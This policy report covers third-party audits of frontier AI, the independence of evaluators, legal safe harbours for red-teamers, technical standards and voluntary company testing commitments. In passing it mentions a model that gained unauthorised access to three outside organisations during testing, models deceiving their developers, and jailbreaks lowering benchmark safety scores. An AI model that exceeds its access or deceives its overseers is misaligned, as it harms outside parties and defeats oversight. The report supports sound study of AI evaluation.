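The draft Great American AI Act, which members of the House released on 4 June 2026, would require audits of the largest developers twice a year. It would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). On 23 July, Representative Jay Obernolte and colleagues from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from that draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It would require independent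 audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI supports the bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). So does Fathom (2026), a group that campaigns for verification organisations and calls the bill the most complete federal framework for them so far. Neither proposal has become law.

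Under a licensing system, a public body approves private assessors and developers hire from the approved list. How much this achieves depends heavily on who decides what level of risk is acceptable. If the developer decides, as it does in Illinois, a licensed assessor can only check that the company has been consistent. If each verification organisation decides for itself, developers will tend to choose the most tolerant one. If the government decides, officials have to define acceptable risk with a number or a clear description, which American legislators have so far avoided doing. Illinois and California define how much harm counts as a catastrophe, but not how likely one has to be before a company must hold back its model.

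Licensing bodies also need to be able to recognise a bad test, or their licences will be of little use. California's designations will come from a general administrative agency, while Massachusetts would have its attorney general explore licences. Neither office has CAISI's experience of testing models.

The frequency of audits also matters. An auditor who visited Anthropic once a year might read about its three unreleased models of late 2026 long after staff had started using them. An audit every six months would be better, and the 120-day cycle in Massachusetts would be better still.

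The Illinois act provides only for civil penalties, and only the attorney general can sue for them. The maximum for a repeated violation is $3 million, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 80 minutes. An assessor's findings would carry much more weight if courts could order a new audit by a different firm or suspend a release until the company completed a missing test.

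*The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the FRONTIER Act a real step forward but argues that oversight starts too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. An auditor can trust a test log that software wrote during the run more than a summary an employee wrote eight months later, when everyone knew how the release had turned out.

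### Scarce auditors and lenient ones

The most immediate objection is that hardly anyone is qualified. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) expects a small pool of candidates for the Illinois work. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the institutional independence the act requires. According to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because the field lacks objective standards for judging auditors. It warned that a register without clear standards would lead to inconsistent or questionable audits and create distrust.

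Supporters can answer that accounting firms will hire AI researchers if the law guarantees the firms customers, and that the Massachusetts amendment would fund new evaluators. California has made it easier to become an auditor by treating licensed accountants who follow their profession's independence and competence rules as meeting the state's own. These measures will produce plenty of registered auditors, but it is less clear that they will produce people who can tell a good test for biological risk from a bad one. The shortage of qualified people is much more serious for model evaluation than for checking records.

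Lenient auditing may be harder to fix than a shortage of auditors. Supporters of AI audits often point to financial auditing, where auditors stake their reputations on the accounts they sign. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the firm that approved Enron's accounts and collapsed after the energy company's fraud came out. But the risk to its reputation did not stop Andersen from approving the accounts. Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000, and a dispute over the books would have put both fees at risk.

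After Enron, Congress banned most such side work for audit clients and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. The board's inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, and a weak audit does not mean the accounts were wrong. Still, financial auditing has a century of practice, detailed standards and a public inspector, and AI auditing has none of these yet.

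The best evidence on how to fix auditors' incentives comes from factory pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors, who were paid fixed fees from a central fund and had their work checked by repeat measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that pollution was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

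This is strong evidence that what auditors report depends partly on who chooses and pays them. None of the AI laws or bills described here assigns assessors at random, though the pooled funding in Massachusetts would be a step towards that. The Gujarat system may also be hard to copy in full, because it is harder for a second inspector to check a judgement that a model's remaining risk is "low" than to measure the same chimney again. Repeating a sample of the evaluator's tests would expose invented scores, but not a poor choice of tests.

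### Liability shields and false assurance

A company could also use an audit to defend itself in court. An earlier version of SB 813 might have protected developers of certified models from liability, according to a summary in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Developers would then gain most from the certificate that was easiest to get, and an injured person would have to rebut the assessor's opinion as well as the company's legal defense.

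California's final text removes most of this danger. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can show the jury its clean report, but the plaintiff can respond by showing that the auditor never tested the feature that caused the injury. Removing the shield also removes a reason for companies to volunteer, and SB 813 is voluntary, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A stronger reason to volunteer would probably have to come from insurers and large customers.

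Even when it offers no legal protection, a favourable report can reassure people more than it should. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important risks or "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Employers could decide for themselves whether the law covered their software. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18.

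In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology argues that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise than an internal review. But it adds that evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to are notoriously hard to build. Independence does not solve that problem, because an honest outside assessor using a bad test will get the same misleading score as the developer.

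The case for these laws is therefore strongest for simple questions, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised. An outsider can check this reliably, and companies that expect the check are more likely to run the tests. Concluding that a model is safe requires far more evidence. Auditors could reduce confusion between the two by stating the scope of their work in the first line of the report, such as "we checked compliance and did not test the model".

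### Research without the developer's consent

Some outside testers examine models without asking the developer's permission. A researcher might open an ordinary account, try to get the chatbot to explain how to produce a nerve agent, and publish the results. She funds her own work, chooses her subject and controls publication, so she is more independent in those respects than a hired auditor. But she has poor access to the model and bears the legal risk herself.

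An independent evaluator who tries to defeat a model's safeguards often breaches the developer's terms of service, so the developer can close her account and perhaps sue. In the United States, she may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, and a copyright law against bypassing technical locks. The Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and research into biased or dangerous answers may not count as security research.

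*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers make two promises to people who do research in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue them for their research, and the technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend their accounts for it. The legal promise is of limited use without the technical one, because a researcher who has lost her account cannot finish the work.

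Criminals could claim to be researchers to get safe-harbour protection. Longpre and colleagues suggest that a university or another independent body could vet researchers in advance, or that companies could give suspended users a proper appeal. They also note that some companies with safe-harbour policies kept the sole right to decide who had acted in good faith. A researcher whose findings embarrass such a company has to rely on its goodwill.

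In October 2024, US copyright officials declined to create an exemption for this kind of AI research. They reasoned that the main obstacles were terms of service and account bans, which an exemption would not remove.

The EU Code has gone furthest, requiring its signatories to give some independent evaluators free access to their models after release and barring legal or technical retaliation against them for testing or publishing. Evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or make threats, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure. The company normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days. Because evaluators apply for this access, someone who tests a public chatbot without applying may not be covered.

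Protection from lawsuits does not ensure that a flaw reaches the people who can fix it. In ordinary software, a researcher usually reports a flaw privately to the manufacturer, allows time for a repair and then publishes. With AI, a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on competitors' models, so a report to one company leaves the others exposed. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes with safe harbours at every major developer, and a shared centre that passes each report to everyone affected.

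American state laws do little for outside researchers who find flaws in AI models. Illinois will let members of the public report critical safety incidents, but these must involve actual harm or a model that deceives its developer in a dangerous way, so a jailbreak that has not yet hurt anyone would not usually qualify. The act protects only employees who work on safety incidents from retaliation. The Massachusetts amendment would forbid developers to discriminate against "any person" who makes a disclosure under its terms. An outside researcher could try to rely on that, although the provision appears among rules written for employees.

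## Technical standards and certification

The laws on audits and outside evaluation give little detail on what makes a test good or a tester competent. Older industries use technical standards and certificates to establish both. An AI company can already get its management of AI certified, but nobody can yet certify that a frontier model is safe to release, because experts have not agreed on a test the model would have to pass.

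### From a test to a certificate

Fire doors show how certification works. A standard describes a furnace test and how many minutes the door must hold back the flames. An accreditation body checks that a laboratory has a suitable furnace and trained staff. The laboratory tests a door in the furnace, and a certifier reviews the results, inspects the factory and issues a certificate. Building rules or an insurer then require certified doors, which gives the manufacturer a reason to pay for testing and certification.

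Standards also govern the organizations that do this work. Most come from ISO and the IEC, two international bodies that jointly publish computing standards. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* lists those relevant to AI, including ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories, 17065 for product certifiers, 17021-1 for certifiers of management systems, and 17011 for the accreditation bodies that supervise them.

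| Link | A company's management of AI | A high-risk AI product in the EU | The dangers of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ISO/IEC 42001 | One harmonised standard, others in draft | No agreed tests or limits |
| Approval of examiners | Accreditation bodies approve certifiers | Member states designate "notified bodies" | None |
| Examination | The certifier audits the company | Usually the company itself, sometimes a notified body | Developers, hired evaluators and government institutes, each with its own methods |
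| Effect | Customers may demand the certificate | The company may sell the product | No certificate to give effect to |

An accreditation body could assess a model-testing laboratory under ISO/IEC 17025 today, but it would have to judge methods the laboratory had designed itself. The EU's AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators of the most powerful models should have, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. This is an early step towards approving such evaluators. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, but it does not require a certificate.

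### What NIST recommends

Much American guidance builds on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary document that divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Testing falls mostly under "measure", where organisations should choose measurements for the risks they have identified, test the system in conditions like those of real use, and involve independent assessors or staff who did not build it. The framework does not name a benchmark or set a passing score.

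NIST's Generative AI Profile applies the agency's AI Risk Management Framework to models that produce text, images and other content. It lists twelve risks, from help with chemical and biological weapons to confidently stated falsehoods, and suggests actions for each. It also warns that current pre-release tests may be inadequate or may not match how people will use the system. Under Texas's 2025 AI law, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the latest version of the profile.

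NIST's "AI 800" series deals more directly with advanced models. In AI 800-1, a draft on its *Guidelines* (2024) page, NIST asks developers to predict how people might deliberately misuse a model, measure that risk, and compare it with what the same people could do without the model. AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks, from choosing one to running it and reporting the results. In its notice for the AI 800-2 draft, NIST concedes that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are "only beginning to emerge".

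*NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment from Princeton on AI 800-2, argues that evaluators should measure reliability as well as accuracy. Suppose two models each score 80 per cent on 100 tasks. One always solves the same 80 tasks, while the other has an 80 per cent chance of solving each task. If every task is run five times, the second model will solve only about 33 of them every time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Average accuracy does not show this difference, which would matter to a hospital choosing between the models.

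AI 800-3 covers the statistical analysis of benchmark results. A benchmark is a sample of possible questions, so every score depends partly on chance. A generalised linear mixed model can account for some questions being harder than others. NIST tried this method on the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, and in many cases it estimated the uncertainty in their scores more precisely than the usual techniques.

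NIST can only advise, so it also tries to help standards bodies write formal standards faster. It writes a "zero draft" with public comments and gives it to a standards committee as a starting point. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* is an outline for one such draft. It puts specific test methods in an appendix, partly because some are not mature.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, wants the appendix to include separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI. Its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) refers NIST to the Forum's own reports on capability tests, risk thresholds and third-party assessments. If NIST agreed, practices that the largest developers wrote for themselves could end up in an international standard. These companies' advice is useful because they have run many of the tests in question, but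 they would also be helping to write the rules for judging their own models.

### What a 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI, applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI products or services, according to *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, CEN-CENELEC's page on the standard's planned adoption in Europe. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. It must also define and document how it tests its systems, but it chooses the tests and the criteria.

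A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets out what certifiers' auditors need to know and how certifiers should calculate the length of an audit. Both standards have been published, which completes the certification system for AI management.

The certificate gives little information about how dangerous a model is. A three-person company that sorts invoices can hold the same certificate as a company that develops advanced models. Suppose a developer decides to ask each new model 50 questions about biological weapons and to release the model if it answers fewer than 30 at expert level. One model answers 22, a manager signs the form, and the company releases the model. The certifier can confirm that all this happened, but does not have to assess whether 30 was a sensible limit or whether the model would have answered 45 with better prompts and a search tool.

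Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. In the summer of 2026, one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. The certifier did not necessarily make a mistake, since its job was to examine how the company managed AI, and a well-managed company can still build a model that behaves unexpectedly. But a customer who took the certificate as evidence about the model's behaviour would have misunderstood it. The certificate is more useful for showing that someone is responsible for each decision and keeps the records that investigators will need after an accident.

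### The ISO series on testing

The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers the testing of AI systems. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2025) is an overview that adapts an older software testing series to AI. Part 3 covers verification and validation, or checking that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose. The methods in the draft (ISO/IEC, 2026) include simulation, evaluation and formal methods (mathematical proofs about how a system behaves).

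Part 7 covers red-teaming. ISO/IEC intends it to define the terms, help testers identify risks and routes of attack, and explain how to plan and carry out an assessment. It could give companies and regulators the common definition of red-teaming that they lack. But work began only in April 2025, and Germany's standards body lists the project as an approved work item, which is an early stage.

Singapore proposed part 8, on testing systems that produce text from prompts, in April 2026, according to InDiplomacy (2026). SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems* calls it the first international standard of its kind, but so far a working group has only prepared a draft. ISO/IEC describes part 8 as building on part 7, which is also unfinished. All four parts are technical specifications, which ISO uses for subjects not yet ready for a full international standard.

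| Document | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Managing AI risk in general | Final since January 2023; the White House called for a revision in July 2025 |
| NIST Generative AI Profile | Generative models | Final since July 2024 |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Deliberate misuse of powerful models | Second public draft, January 2025 |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | First public draft; comments closed in March 2026 |
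| NIST AI 800-3 | Statistics for evaluations | Published |
| NIST zero draft on testing | Testing of AI in general | Outline, 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management of AI | Published in 2023; European adoption in consultation |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers of AI management | Published in 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-2 | Overview of AI testing | Published in November 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-3 | Verification and validation | Late draft, 2026 |
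| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | Red-teaming | Approved work item |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Systems that generate text | Approved work item, with a working draft |

### Presumption of conformity in Europe

European law can give a standard much more force. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write a standard that supports a particular law. Once they publish it, the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the law's requirements and, if it does, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed, or "harmonised", standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning officials must assume it complies with the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

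Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, a use the AI Act treats as high-risk. If the company follows a harmonised standard on quality management, an official who thinks its quality management breaks the law has to show why. If it doesn't follow the standard, the company has to persuade the official that its own approach is good enough. This presumption of conformity covers only quality management, so the company must still show that its rankings are accurate.

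For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the company assesses its own product and declares that it complies, without an outside certifier, even where a harmonised standard exists. The AI Act does not provide for certificates for general-purpose models, and the AI Office supervises their developers directly.

These developers also have no harmonised standard to follow. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested one, according to the European Parliament research note *AI Act*. The Commission presents the Code as a comparable tool. Developers can rely on it until a harmonised standard for models appears, but only a harmonised standard would give them the presumption of conformity.

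CEN and CENELEC's AI committee has published 18 standards and related documents and is developing another 35, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. The published documents include a report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists. Only one, EN 18286, so far supports the AI Act as a harmonised standard. It describes how companies that provide AI systems should set up and maintain a quality management system, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It became a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

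Two other important standards, both from CEN-CENELEC, are still in draft. *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *prEN 18282*, which covers cybersecurity, went out to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026.

### How the delay changed the law

The Commission asked for the standards on high-risk AI in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. To save time, they adopted an exceptional measure in October 2025 that lets them skip the usual formal vote on a draft if the consultation on it goes well. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the consultation then have to wait for the next version. A standard may therefore be published with a mistake that a national body has already found.

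The delay also moved the AI Act's own dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, explains that late standards and slow preparations in the member states had made compliance more burdensome than expected. It gave companies more time:

| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
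| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | No change |

The lack of standards therefore led to a delay for companies that sell high-risk systems, but not for developers of frontier models, who already had the Code.

The Omnibus also addresses the shortage of examiners. Notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may, under certain conditions, assess the AI in them for 18 months from 27 July 2026 without a separate designation under the AI Act. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules for those products apply, so the bodies will need the designation to continue. For some systems that the AI Office supervises, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model, the Commission will carry out any outside assessment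 the law requires before sale. It will therefore both approve these systems and enforce the rules on them.

### AEF-1, a standard for evaluators

Private groups have tried to fill some of the gaps. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, wrote AEF-1, a standard of about 19 pages that sets out the conditions for a credible third-party evaluation. It applies to evaluators and sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

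SecureBio, a member that tests models for biological risks, helped write AEF-1 and groups its own practices under five of the standard's headings: access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparent methods, and sensitive information. It asks developers for a version of the model without safety filters or safety training, and says in its report if the access was too limited. It never accepts funding that depends on the results. Developers may ask it to redact confidential business information, but not unfavourable findings.

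SecureBio also goes beyond AEF-1 in some ways. It keeps a set of test tasks that it shares with no one and compares a model's scores on them with its scores on other tasks. If a model scored 80 per cent on the shared tasks and 55 per cent on equally difficult secret ones, it might have seen the shared tasks in training.

AEF-1 has no accreditation body, and evaluators fill in its checklist themselves. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that its rules on conflicts of interest have many gaps. On the checklist, evaluators state whether their staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. They can truthfully answer no even if a staff member left the company last month or is negotiating for a job there. In one assessment of Anthropic, the checklist recorded "No" while an evaluator was discussing a job with the company. The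 journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks its authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 bars the developer from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire agreed in November 2026 to assess OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

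Bak-Coleman's earlier essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), adds that many of the Forum's members have overlapping staff and depend on the same circle of donors concerned with AI risk. He does not show that any of these ties changed a result. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts, which an honest evaluator could read as covering job talks. But his criticism of the checklist is right, and adding one question about the past four years and any pending job offers would close its largest gap.

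In September, before Bak-Coleman published either essay, the AI Evaluator Forum asked for more in an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it. The signatories say that no frontier AI company should own or govern these evaluators or have other significant business with them, which would rule out control by a competitor. They also ask for access equal to that of highly privileged employees, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. They want conditions like these "standardized, codified, and enforced", but nobody enforces them at present.

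### MLCommons and Singapore

MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes a safety benchmark called AILuminate. The first full version, released in December 2024, covers twelve kinds of hazard, including violent crime, hate and help with chemical or biological weapons. It uses 24,000 prompts and keeps half of them secret so that developers cannot train on them. Other AI models judge the answers, and each system receives one of five grades from "poor" to "excellent".

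The grades from "poor" to "very good" depend on how a system's failure rate compares with that of a reference system. If the reference gave unacceptable answers to 2 per cent of prompts, a system that failed on 0.8 per cent would be "very good", and one that failed on 7 per cent would be "poor". "Excellent" requires acceptable answers to at least 99.9 per cent of prompts, which none of the systems in the first results achieved.

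These grades are easy for buyers to use and are perhaps the closest thing AI models have to a product label. However, they measure how a chatbot answers ordinary users, not what a determined attacker could get from it. When MLCommons added jailbreaks in a trial version in 2025, the models' average safety score fell by about 20 percentage points. A good grade on the ordinary benchmark therefore should not reassure anyone worried about skilled misuse.

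Singapore's AI Verify, which the government launched in 2022, combines technical tests with checks on a company's procedures. It lets a company show customers how its system performs against recognised principles. It does not set pass marks or guarantee that a system is safe. A later toolkit, Project Moonshot, adds benchmarks and red-teaming for language models.

In 2025 Singapore ran an assurance pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included tools for hospitals and banks. Participants found that the hardest part was often deciding what to test, because general benchmarks were little help in judging, for example, whether a summary of a patient's records was good enough for a doctor. Few organisations had suitable test data, so testers had to create their own, including unusual and hostile cases. Testers also learned more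 when they checked the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. AI graders were useful when people wrote careful instructions and checked a sample of the grades.

The pilot was small and its participants were volunteers, so it cannot show how well ordinary companies test. It does suggest that one standard test for all AI products would miss many of the failures that matter to users. The pilot also tested applications, and a bank's experience with its customer-service chatbot is of little use in judging whether a frontier model could help with a cyberattack.

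### Whether standards can keep up

Supporters argue that common standards would make evaluation cheaper and more trustworthy. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* says that if different countries' rules relied on the same tests, companies could sell abroad at lower cost and new firms could enter the market more easily. It also describes NIST's zero drafts as a way to develop standards faster.

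The record so far supports the sceptics. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) found in November 2024 that no standards existed to promote the quality or legitimacy of evaluations of general-purpose models. Two years later, the European Commission has still not requested any. The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI two months after GPT-4's release, and the first harmonised standard arrived 41 months later. If it requested a standard for frontier models in January 2027 and the work took as long, the standard would arrive in June 2030.

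Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* argues that testers cannot check an AI system once and declare it verified, because the same input can produce different outputs and an update can change the system's behaviour. A certificate for a model would therefore need to name the exact version, its tools and its safeguards, and to lapse when any of them changed significantly.

Experts agree least about the tests that matter most for severe risks. The International Network's July guidance on automated tests does not cover red-teaming or the interpretation of results, and it refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents. A standard on those subjects today might make every laboratory use the same poor method, and companies could cite their compliance when something went wrong.

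But these objections apply to some parts of a standard more than others. Testers could already agree to record the model version, report how many attempts they allowed, keep some tasks secret and state what access they had. Those requirements would probably still make sense in five years. Specific test tasks become outdated much faster, because developers train on them or models learn to solve them all. China's standard for chatbots deals with this by fixing the pass marks and requiring companies to update their question banks every month. Experts can also write detailed rules quickly, as they did with the EU's Code, which they drafted in about nine months.

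Another drawback of haste is that it reduced openness. The two European bodies saved time by postponing comments on their drafts, when outsiders already found the process hard to follow. One critic asked the Commission about the two bodies' transparency rules and the range of experts on their AI committee, then complained to the European Ombudsman. On 27 November 2026 the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to ensure more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Openness matters most in setting limits on acceptable risk, such as how much help with a biological weapon is too much. Unlike the choice of how to run a test, which engineers can make, this is a political decision, and a technical committee that few people can observe is poorly suited to make it.

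## What companies have promised, and whether they keep it

AI companies have made public promises about testing, usually at a government's request. No regulator can fine a company simply for breaking one of these promises, but the rules on safety frameworks in California and the EU grew out of them.

| Promise | Companies | Main promise on testing | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 16 by July 2024 | Internal and external red-teaming | Never withdrawn, never monitored |
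| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 at first, more later | Thresholds, safety frameworks, no release above a threshold | Partly copied into law; companies have weakened the last part |
| G7 Hiroshima code, 2023 | Any that choose to report | Evaluation of risks, with red-teaming as one method | Second version of the reporting scheme under way |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 13 | Evaluations in more languages and cultures | Voluntary |

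### From the White House to Seoul

The Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023, eight more companies in September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) reproduces the wording. The companies promised that their own staff and independent experts would red-team major new models, giving "significant attention" to biological, chemical and radiological risks; cyber abilities; the use of tools, including control of physical systems; self-replication; and societal risks such as bias. They also promised to publish their safety evaluations and the results of adversarial tests.

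The July version of the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company had not promised to red-team a new model that was slightly weaker than GPT-4. In September the White House changed the commitments to cover models more powerful than the company's own best model.

The companies said they would keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, included an interim reporting duty that covered dangers close to four of the five areas, all except societal risks. Trump later revoked the order, which ended the legal duty but left the promises in place.

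The Seoul commitments are more demanding. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. They also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, check how close each model is to them, and consider the results of outside evaluators "as appropriate". They would not develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risks below the thresholds. They could revise their approach if they publicly explained why.

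Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, were among the 16 companies that promised to publish a safety framework. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that neither had done so more than a year after the deadline. This is the clearest broken promise on the list. Mistral has also signed the EU Code, so it may have shown European officials a framework that it has not published.

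### Hiroshima and New Delhi

The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct lists 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. Companies do not sign the code, but since February 2025 they can answer 39 questions about their practices. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the answers. It does not endorse or certify the companies it lists, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

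*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the first 24 reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. Companies described their red-teaming but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would let a reader judge how well it worked. Most also didn't separate what they already did from what they planned. This was partly because many of the questions asked whether a company did something, not how.

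OECD (2025) was more positive about the same round, finding that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risks, including adversarial testing. Both findings can be true, since a company can have good methods but describe them vaguely. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a second version of the framework has since opened to a wider range of companies, and the next review will draw on reports received by 1 September 2026.

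At the India summit in February 2026, 13 developers made the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to Asianet Newsable. They promised to publish anonymised data on how people use AI and to strengthen evaluations in under-represented languages and cultural settings. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports that companies may choose their own evaluation methods.

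Better testing across languages is worth having, as the government institutes' joint exercise in ten languages showed. But the New Delhi text adds nothing on thresholds or severe risks. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that people urgently discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors, but none of it reached the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, however, called it a good sign that there were any commitments at all. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, quotes both.

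### Scores for the White House promises

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every item and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

Three of the indicators concerned red-teaming:

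| Indicator | Evidence needed for a point | Companies with the point |
|---|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | A description separate from outside work, covering misuse, societal risks and national security | 7 of 16 |
| External red-teaming | A structured exercise with independent experts; rewards for reporting flaws did not count | 8 of 16 |
| Coverage | All the risk areas in the commitment | 2 of 16 |

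Adobe, for example, got no point for internal red-teaming because it disclosed that it had red-teamed its image generator, Firefly, but not which risks it looked for. Amazon missed the coverage point because the researchers found no evidence that it tested for self-replication or the effects of tool use. Anthropic and OpenAI earned that point, but the researchers may not have applied the criterion evenly, because their note on Anthropic's score does not mention tool use.

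Companies averaged 35 per cent on red-teaming and 53 per cent across all eight commitments. OpenAI had the highest overall score, at 83 per cent, and Apple the lowest, at 13 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average is 17 per cent in the study's abstract and 23 per cent in its results.

Companies whose models produce no audio or images automatically received all four points for labelling AI-generated content. Excluding those points lowers Anthropic's score from 24 out of 30 (80 per cent) to 20 out of 26 (77 per cent).

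A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may have done the work privately, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. The red-teaming scores therefore measure disclosure, not the share of companies that tested their models. A high score also doesn't show that the promise changed anything, because OpenAI and Anthropic might have red-teamed their models anyway.

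### Scores for the safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks that companies had published since the Seoul summit against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

Low marks against the standards of nuclear power are not surprising in such a young field. A hypothetical company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent, which is more telling because at least one developer had already made each of the promises behind that score. The others would find it hard to argue that those promises are impractical. The frameworks were particularly weak on how much risk a company would accept, with every developer scoring below 25 per cent. Most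 also scored near zero on looking for unidentified dangers.

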